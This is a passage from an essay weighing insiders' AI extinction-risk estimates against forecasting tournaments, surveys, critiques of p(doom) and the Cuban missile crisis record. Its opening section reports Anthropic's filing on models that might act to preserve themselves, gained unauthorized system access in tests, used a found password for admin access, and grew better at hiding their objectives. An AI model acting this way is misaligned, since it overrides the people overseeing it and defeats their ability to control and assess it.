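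Anthropic was more direct about the risk of losing control of its systems. It wrote in its own voice that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", either because developers had specified the wrong objective or because the systems were trying to preserve themselves. It added that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around some of them.

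Journalists mostly treated Anthropic's S-1 as a confession. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "unusually candid" and the first in modern history to go to such "existential extremes". By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

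The length of the warnings doesn't settle which reading is right. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Mills put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, more than four times what Meta wrote before its own share sale. But Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't usually seen as a threat to humanity, used 50,400. Much of Anthropic's text is about computing contracts, reliance on a few large customers, lawsuits and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

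The filing is a different sort of evidence from a post on X because of the legal liability attached to it. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in a prospectus, or over the omission of an important fact, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out in September that Anthropic had faced few consequences for what it said about existential risk over the previous five years, but now officers and directors would have to sign what the company wrote about it.

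An investor who loses money may be able to sue a company over a missing warning, but will struggle to show harm from an unnecessary one. A specific warning can also protect the company in court if its more hopeful statements turn out to be wrong. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list even remote dangers. A company whose directors privately put the risk of extinction at 0.1% would probably publish much the same warning as one whose directors put it at 10%, so reading the warning should hardly change anyone's estimate.

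Forecasters also risk counting Hubinger twice. By the time Reuters described the draft, he had told tens of millions of people that AI could kill everyone, so Anthropic could hardly have left out that concerns existed "within our organization". A forecaster who has already taken account of his post learns very little from Anthropic's acknowledgment that it has employees like him.

The filing is more useful where Anthropic described past events. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Elsewhere it acknowledged that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure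 how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Statements like these are specific enough to be proved false, and a company could face serious consequences if they were. They give a forecaster some reason to raise the probability that developers will fail to control a future system, though they don't show how such a failure would lead to everyone's death.

Investors are also the wrong audience for an estimate of extinction risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about risks to everyone else. We can't infer what buyers thought of those risks from the strong demand for the shares. Somebody who expects humanity to die out has no financial reason to avoid Anthropic's stock, because cash would be equally worthless. The share price mostly reflects how much money the company might make if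 humanity survives.

### Who joins and who leaves

Many people who work on AI safety took the job because they were already afraid of AI. A 2021 survey gives some idea of how much difference this makes. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied. Their median probability was 20% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

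AI researchers in general give lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Part of the gap comes from the questions, since Bensinger's outcome covers many futures in which nobody dies. A good deal of the rest probably comes from who was asked, since most of Grace's respondents had not chosen a career in preventing disaster.

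Other people think AI is too dangerous to build, so they refuse to work on it or they leave. Ball recalled in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. Coxon joined Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety and resigned about two months later. When people like them leave, the average fear among the remaining staff falls.

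A made-up example shows how large the two effects can be. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 700 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 200 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 50%. Their average is 7.7%. The companies' safety teams hire 14 of the calm researchers, 30 of the worried ones and 30 of the very alarmed ones, which gives the teams an average of 24.5%:

(14 × 1% + 30 × 10% + 30 × 50%) / 74 ≈ 24.5%

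Now suppose all 30 of the very alarmed researchers decide they can't be part of it and quit. The average among the 44 who stay is about 7.1%, slightly below the average for the whole field. Nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their mind. An outsider who knew only the teams' average would not know whether to adjust it up or down.

In practice, forecasters rarely see an average for the whole staff and instead hear from the people who speak in public. That group still includes people who resigned in protest. Hinton and Coxon became much better known after they left, and journalists still quote them for their inside knowledge. Alarmed people who never joined are harder to find because nobody seeks them out as insiders. Selection therefore probably makes the published numbers too high as a guide to what AI researchers believe, although it gives no reason to think any one person's number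 is wrong.

Selection can't explain why someone changes their mind after taking the job. But public statements rarely include the estimate the person held when they started, so outsiders can seldom tell whether it has changed.

### Lower numbers from outside

A much lower estimate from people who had studied the danger closely but taken no part in building AI would be a reason to mark the insiders' numbers down. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, at first with only superforecasters or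 only experts and later with both. They could win money for accurate forecasts on questions with near-term answers and for persuasive explanations.

Karger and colleagues defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

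These definitions matter a lot when comparing the tournament's forecasts with an insider's. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" covers at least as much as the tournament's definition of catastrophe, so it should be compared with the tournament's catastrophe figures of 2.13% and 12%, though even those cover too narrow a range of outcomes.

Hubinger did mean extinction. If the yearly risk is constant, a 0.38% chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.005% a year. His 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 200 times as high. It is also about 27 times the yearly rate given by the tournament's AI experts, so he disagrees with specialists as well as with generalists who know little about the technology.

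Four months of argument did very little to bring the two groups together. Perhaps they hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, so in the spring of 2023 the institute ran a smaller study to find out. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them spend eight weeks reading and debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the end, the concerned group's median was 20%, down from 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, almost unchanged.

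| Study | Group | AI-caused event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 forecasts | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
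| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 forecasts | Sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned participants | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |

The two sides were much closer on a broader question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to lead to a very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction, the replacement of humans by AI, or a steep fall in population or well-being. The median answer was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but they expected it to take far longer and leave more people alive than the concerned group did.

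A forecaster shouldn't simply adopt the superforecasters' figures as the neutral answer. Those in the tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and later scoring of the tournament's short-run questions showed that they had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had. They earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, often with similar past cases to count, whereas the question of extinction by 2100 has no such precedents and won't resolve for decades.

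The tournament's experts also have a selection problem. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has treated AI as a leading threat to humanity for years. So neither the experts' 3% nor the figures from inside the companies are a clean measure of what people conclude from studying AI.

The survey by Grace and colleagues has much less of this weakness, and its median hides a wide spread of opinion. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an outcome about as bad. That puts Hubinger well within the normal range for his profession, though these researchers were answering a questionnaire, and most had probably spent much less time on the question than the tournament's participants. The median also doubled to 10% when the question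 described humans failing to control advanced AI, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause the same outcome. People who had worked out their estimates carefully would not have rated the narrower event more likely than the broader one.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In its first results, the typical panellist expected AI to change society a great deal, but more slowly than the heads of the leading companies had predicted. Those early questions were mainly about the speed and effects of AI, so they address only part of the disagreement about catastrophe.

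Inside knowledge from working at a lab may not help with the most important part of the forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement between their two groups. They found that even the best question would be expected to close only a small fraction of the gap. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI has a real advantage on those near-term questions, but most of the disagreement about extinction is over how a world full of powerful AI would unfold.

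## The view that the numbers carry no information

Some critics don't want to adjust insiders' probabilities up or down, because they think nobody can estimate the chance of extinction at all. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) set out the case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, applying it to superforecasters as well as to people who build AI.

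Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments basing policy on these forecasts. Officials who impose a restriction have to justify it to the people it hurts, such as companies that want to use openly released AI models, and "an expert thinks it's 10%" is a weak explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

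### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: counting similar past events, calculating the figure from a theory of how the event happens, or pointing to a good forecasting record.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but a forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave could still count failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction from AI differs from such cases only in degree, but they think the difference is extreme. People have proposed extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes.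 We can't use any of these to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

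Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, is part of a project that tries something similar. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. But an AI takeover may not be a larger version of an expensive software failure in the way that a large asteroid is a larger version of a small one.

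In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used an explicit model to calculate about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that such averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The four possible answers are 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%. Their average is 6.5%, nearly all of which comes from the one case where both probabilities are 50%.

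The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. If someone who was good at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it. They also think ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap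 between forecast and outcome.

Those totals are enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects the comparison more than skill does, and because hardly any of the questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, one or two thousand would probably be enough under the logarithmic score. A habit of saying 10% about events that happen 1% of the time would show up within a few dozen questions. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to extinction is therefore the more serious problem for judging Hubinger's number.

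Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove any biases the forecasters share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100%. Extra reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect what people have written more than it reflects the danger.

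### Reputation in place of data

Shendruk applied the argument to Hubinger's 10% estimate about a week after Hubinger's post, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk wrote that the number persuades people because of who said it: "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method." Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that people take these numbers as expert estimates, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold accepts that rough probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs. He doesn't object to warnings, but wants insiders to leave out the number.

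Hinton came close to agreeing with this view. Harford noted that in the BBC interview where Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Trusting a source can still be reasonable. Patients trust a surgeon about the risks of an operation because the surgeon has seen many such operations. Hubinger's reputation comes from alignment research, not from forecasting extinctions, so Shendruk is right that the percent sign gives his judgement unearned authority. But Shendruk also relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models", which they made about the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Hubinger does have private evidence, though it bears on only part of his forecast.

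### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to give a probability still have to decide what to do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make the decision worthwhile.

Suppose a government could pass a safety rule that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of whatever risk of extinction exists. If it values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, the rule is worth passing when the probability of extinction, p, satisfies

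p × 0.1 × 8.2 billion × $10 million > $100 billion, so p > 0.0012%

That is about one in 82,000. If a minister accepts those values but rejects the rule because the risk is unknowable, the minister is acting as if the risk were lower than that or the rule wouldn't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would find this calculation alarming. With billions of lives at stake, almost any probability of catastrophe seems to justify almost any sacrifice, so an invented 1% could lead a government to halt AI development. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This avoids the problem for measures that require little sacrifice, but rejecting a more demanding one still requires some judgment of how likely catastrophe is.

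They do have such a view. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commented under the essay that this much uncertainty should weaken that claim too. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that her number was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their cut-off for a techno-optimist near 0.015%.

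A rough number can also matter to a private person. The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't know how worried to be about AI. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he doubted that he could look his young grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce it. That choice would hardly change if the true figure were 25% or 35%.

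### What vague words hide

Insiders could take Gold's advice and warn people in words, but words can leave readers unsure how likely the danger is. In March 1951, the board that approved US intelligence estimates wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who served on the board, what odds the phrase stood for.

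Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, and recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the sentence's wording together without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was. President Kennedy's military advisers caused a similar misunderstanding when they used the phrase "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

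The 2023 statement on extinction has the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless called it "admirably blunt" for leaving out numbers, though they disagreed with its substance.

When analysts knew only that an event was neither certain nor impossible, Kent wanted them to call it "possible" without giving odds, so that readers would at least make contingency plans. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts could reasonably put human extinction from AI in that category.

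Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They scored the original percentages, then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score.

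| Form of expression | Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US intelligence phrases, such as "even chance" | 7, unequal | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| An equal division of the scale | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Phrases such as "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The percentage increases in the superforecasters' errors look large partly because those errors were small to begin with, and a few questions pushed up the averages. Even so, rounding their forecasts into two categories made their scores 142% worse on the median question, so their exact numbers clearly contained information that rounding removed.

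The tournament's questions, however, were about events such as elections and economic growth, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. None of the questions ran for several years or concerned anything like human extinction, so the tournament didn't test forecasts like Hubinger's.

The results for small probabilities are also less clear. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% into one category, superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy. For the whole group, the Brier score got 3.4% worse on average but improved by 0.5% on the median question. Under the logarithmic score, rounding these forecasts helped the whole group both on average and on the median question. Fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore seem worth keeping only from people who are good at making them, and nobody has shown that skill in forecasting extinction.

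Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 1% both fall in that lowest category. Rounding would turn each into about 7% and erase a tenfold disagreement. The study gives a good reason to ask both for numbers, but we can't tell from it whether the difference between their answers reflects knowledge or noise.

### Imprecise numbers as evidence

Critics of p(doom) often conflate two claims. One is that the number is imprecise, so an insider who says 10% could as reasonably have said 2% or 30%. The other is that hearing the number shouldn't change anyone's mind.

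Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that the numbers are imprecise, and they give good reasons why a government shouldn't base a costly ban on an unexplained number. But a sensible outside forecaster would still take the numbers into account, just as a sensible neighbour would consider hearsay that a court can exclude.

Hubinger's number would carry no information only if he were just as likely to say "more than 10%" whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to arguing this when they suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people held before they joined the field. Few people changed their minds in the tournament, which fits that suspicion, but Christiano said AI's mathematical results had changed his view.

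Some people go further and hold that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, attributes this position to two speakers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share it. They "largely agree" that one-off events can have probabilities. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but that charge is hard to reconcile with their concession.

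An insider can make a number more useful by explaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that a single extinction probability can be informative when it comes with a clear time horizon, definition of the outcome, assumptions and evidence. Hubinger's post gave an outcome and a horizon but no evidence or assumptions, so an outsider can't tell how much of his 10% estimate comes from what he has seen at Anthropic.

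The outside forecaster can allow for that by giving the statement a likelihood ratio close to one. Ignoring it would mean being sure that the ratio is exactly one, and none of these critics has shown that.

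## The odds given in the Cuban missile crisis, and what the archives showed

For AI, how far that ratio should be from one is hard to judge because the companies keep most of the relevant evidence secret. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is easier to study. President John F. Kennedy and several of his advisers later gave odds, or something close to odds, on the danger they had been in. Historians have since read many American, Soviet and Cuban documents that none of those men had seen when the crisis ended.

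In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, 90 miles from the American coast. President Kennedy saw photographs of the launch sites on 16 October and spent most of a week debating what to do with a group of advisers, ExComm. On 22 October he announced the discovery on television, demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and ordered the navy to stop more weapons from reaching the island. By Saturday 27 October American forces were preparing to bomb the sites early the following week and then invade. On Sunday the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The historian Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* puts the American arsenal at the time at about 27,000 nuclear weapons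 and the Soviet arsenal at about 3,000.

### What the insiders said, and when

Kennedy's odds were the highest. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported in a 1965 biography, two years after Kennedy's assassination, that the president had put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes this account and traces the main estimates to their original books. Kennedy's estimate was for any war, including one fought only with conventional weapons.

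Later writers changed what the odds referred to. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, presented them as Kennedy's estimate of "the probability of disaster", right after describing the deaths of 100 million Americans and even more Russians. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) called them the odds of nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) also changed their source, reporting that historians, in hindsight, put the odds of war between one in three and even. A forecaster who treated Kennedy and these historians as separate sources would count Kennedy's estimate twice.

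McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the chance of nuclear war had been one in 100. The director of the National Security Archive, Thomas Blanton, whose organization collects declassified documents, reported the figure in a 1997 book review but didn't say when Bundy gave it. Bundy added that the risk could be "very small indeed and still much too large for comfort". In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reported that he considered the risk fairly small because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do.

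Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, was calmer still. "We didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange," he said in a 1989 book by James Blight and David Welch. Dillon had favoured bombing the missile sites from the start, so he had some reason to remember the situation as safe.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, gave no number. He wrote in a 1986 book that he had feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night". He was presumably thinking of a nuclear attack on Washington, but people can fear for their lives whether they put the chance of death at 2% or 50%. Long after he retired, he said the world had come "within a hair's breadth of nuclear war without realizing it". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier memory of being afraid, unless he meant the danger had been even greater than he thought.

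Another estimate comes from Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, mentioned "Nitze's one in ten" in a passage of his 2017 memoir that Milan reproduces in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Insider | Estimate | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, president | Between one in three and even | War | Sorensen, 1965 |
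| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | Feared he would not live out the week | His own death | McNamara, 1986 |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No "real risk" | Nuclear exchange | Blight and Welch, 1989 |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | One in 100 | Nuclear war | Blanton, 1997 |
| Paul Nitze, Pentagon official | One in ten | Nuclear war, apparently | Ellsberg, 2017 |

All of these statements reached the public after the crisis had ended without war, when it was easy for people to remember more or less fear than they had felt. Sorensen is also the only source for Kennedy's odds, so nobody can check them against another witness. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says the first books about the crisis portrayed a heroic president who made the Soviets back down. His success looks more impressive if war had been likely. Sorensen later admitted that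 he had cut references to the deal over Turkey while editing the memoir of the president's brother, Robert, though that doesn't show that he altered the odds.

Kennedy's and Bundy's numbers may also disagree less than they seem to. The two events are connected:

P(nuclear war) = P(war) × P(the war turns nuclear)

Bundy's 1% chance of nuclear war would be consistent with Kennedy's odds of war, between one in three and even, if 2–3% of such wars turned nuclear. According to Walton's *Cold War and Counterrevolution* (1972), Khrushchev told the philosopher Bertrand Russell during the crisis that any war would be "thermonuclear" from the first hour. Khrushchev was trying to scare the Americans off, but if 90% of such wars would have turned nuclear, Kennedy's odds would mean a 30–45% chance of nuclear war. Most of the gap between 1% and roughly one in three therefore depends on what would have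 happened after the first shots, and Kennedy's advisers lacked some important facts about that.

### The forecast that failed in September

American intelligence had already made one bad forecast about Cuba. On 19 September 1962, four weeks before Kennedy saw the photographs, the United States Intelligence Board issued a secret estimate of Soviet intentions there. CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) states that the Soviet Union valued its position in Cuba mainly for "the political advantages to be derived from it". *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a summary sent the day before the estimate, reported the analysts' view that the Soviets were unlikely to install medium-range missiles because of the risk of US intervention, unless Soviet policy changed radically.

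Retelling changed this estimate too. Robert Kennedy, attorney general during the crisis, recalled in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the board had told the president "without reservation" that the Soviets would not make Cuba a strategic base (quoted in Ronald Steel's 1969 review for The New York Review of Books). The telegram shows that the analysts did include a reservation, and that senior officials knew the Soviets might soon be able to hide new weapons behind their anti-aircraft missiles.

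The analysts had a good argument that the Soviets wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets had never stationed them outside their own territory, even in Eastern Europe, and Kennedy had publicly warned them not to. John McCone, the CIA's director, nevertheless guessed correctly in August that they would. He thought the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba made sense only if the Soviets wanted to stop American U-2 spy planes from seeing nuclear missiles there. Max Frankel, who covered the crisis as a reporter, recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* that McCone then left on his honeymoon, so Washington didn't hear his argument for most of September.

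The forecasters got a clear answer in this case, unlike with the odds of war. If "unlikely" meant 20% and McCone would have said 60%, he would have given three times the probability to what the photographs showed. That is useful evidence that he understood Khrushchev better, but it doesn't prove that the analysts reasoned badly, since events with a 20% chance happen fairly often.

Sherman Kent, whose phrase "serious possibility" had confused a colleague in 1951, ran the board that drafted the estimate. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), a classified article, defended its reasoning. He essentially argued that Khrushchev had made the mistake and that analysts can't be expected to predict when an opponent will do something foolish. He had a point, because the United States reacted as forcefully as the analysts had said it would, and Khrushchev had to retreat.

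But a forecast of what a government will do has to allow for its mistakes. Khrushchev believed he could keep the missiles hidden until they were ready and then reveal them in November. The analysts seem to have asked whether the gamble was wise, but they also needed to ask whether he might expect it to succeed. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a critique by a CIA historian, observes that Kent understood many of the traps analysts fall into, and concludes that knowing about them isn't enough.

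ExComm had much the same difficulty in October. Bernstein found that its members never systematically examined why the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba. They hardly considered that Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba from an American invasion or responding to the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy had apparently forgotten that those missiles were already there. Because ExComm's members didn't know Khrushchev's motives, they were poorly placed to give precise odds on how he would end the crisis.

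### Dangers that Washington did not know about

Kennedy's advisers debated an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could use against it. Americans learned of the weapons at a 1992 conference in Havana, where a Soviet general mentioned them so casually that McNamara interrupted to check the translation. The Harvard Gazette reported that there were nine short-range nuclear missiles. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2012, Allison put the number of tactical nuclear weapons at 100 and said the local commander could have launched them without further codes or orders from Moscow.

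Soviet commanders in Cuba were able to launch nuclear weapons, but according to notes published since then, Khrushchev told them after Kennedy's televised speech not to do so without direct orders. His aide Vladimir Malin took the notes at meetings of the Soviet leadership. It is unclear whether the commanders would have obeyed during an American invasion, perhaps with their communications cut. These weapons make it much harder to believe that only two or three wars in a hundred would have turned nuclear.

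The captain of a Soviet submarine may have come close to starting a nuclear war. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, summarises an account that a crew member gave forty years later. The captain, exhausted and under great stress, mistook the charges for real ones, thought that a world war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo. Others calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced.

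The destroyers' attack and the nuclear torpedo are well established, but the captain's order rests largely on that one man's memory. Ellsberg described one officer overruling two others, which makes it sound as if a vote prevented a nuclear war. In Hellman's version, the captain let himself be persuaded. Bernstein wrote only that the captain "apparently" came close to using the weapon. We should probably treat the order as plausible but unproven.

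That same Saturday, Captain Chuck Maultsby of the US Air Force got lost flying a U-2 over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home. Because of the crisis, the Air Force had replaced the American fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones, so each pilot could effectively decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The Soviet and American fighters never met. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that such a flight could "push us to a fateful step" (Dobbs 2008, *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The official history of Maultsby's unit calls his mission "100 percent successful" and leaves out the detour.

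ExComm did know that a Soviet missile had brought down a U-2 over Cuba that day, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. Kennedy changed his mind, which infuriated the military.

The Americans didn't know that Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, had urged Khrushchev to launch the Soviet missiles at the United States before it could attack. Castro was convinced that the Americans were about to invade. He knew about the battlefield weapons and expected an invasion to lead to nuclear war. He had no power to launch the missiles himself. His message may even have made war less likely, if it persuaded an already worried Khrushchev to settle quickly.

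### Signs that both leaders were backing away

The archives also show that one of the most frightening moments of the crisis was less dangerous than it seemed. On the morning of 24 October, as Soviet ships appeared to approach the American blockade, Robert Kennedy felt that "we were on the edge of a precipice with no way off". Dobbs found from American and Soviet records that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours earlier. At the time of the supposed showdown, the American warships were more than 600 kilometres away, according to *Close Shots*, The Moscow Times' review of Dobbs's book. Even Robert Kennedy, a top insider, was terrified of a collision that Khrushchev had already decided to avoid.

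Advisers who didn't know how far Kennedy would go to avoid a war also had good reason to think one more likely than it was. On 27 October he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, provided that both sides kept the deal secret. Only about half of his top advisers knew about the offer. In 1987 Dean Rusk, who had been secretary of state, revealed that Kennedy had been willing to go further and propose a public trade through the United Nations if the crisis dragged on.

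Malin's notes suggest that Khrushchev was equally keen to find a way out. He gave up on the gamble almost as soon as Kennedy announced the blockade. Theodore Voorhees, whose argument the History News Network has set out, says the two leaders hurried to be the first to offer terms the other couldn't refuse. He adds that both knew the United States had about twenty times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Frankel also concludes that the superpowers were never as close to nuclear war as they said in public.

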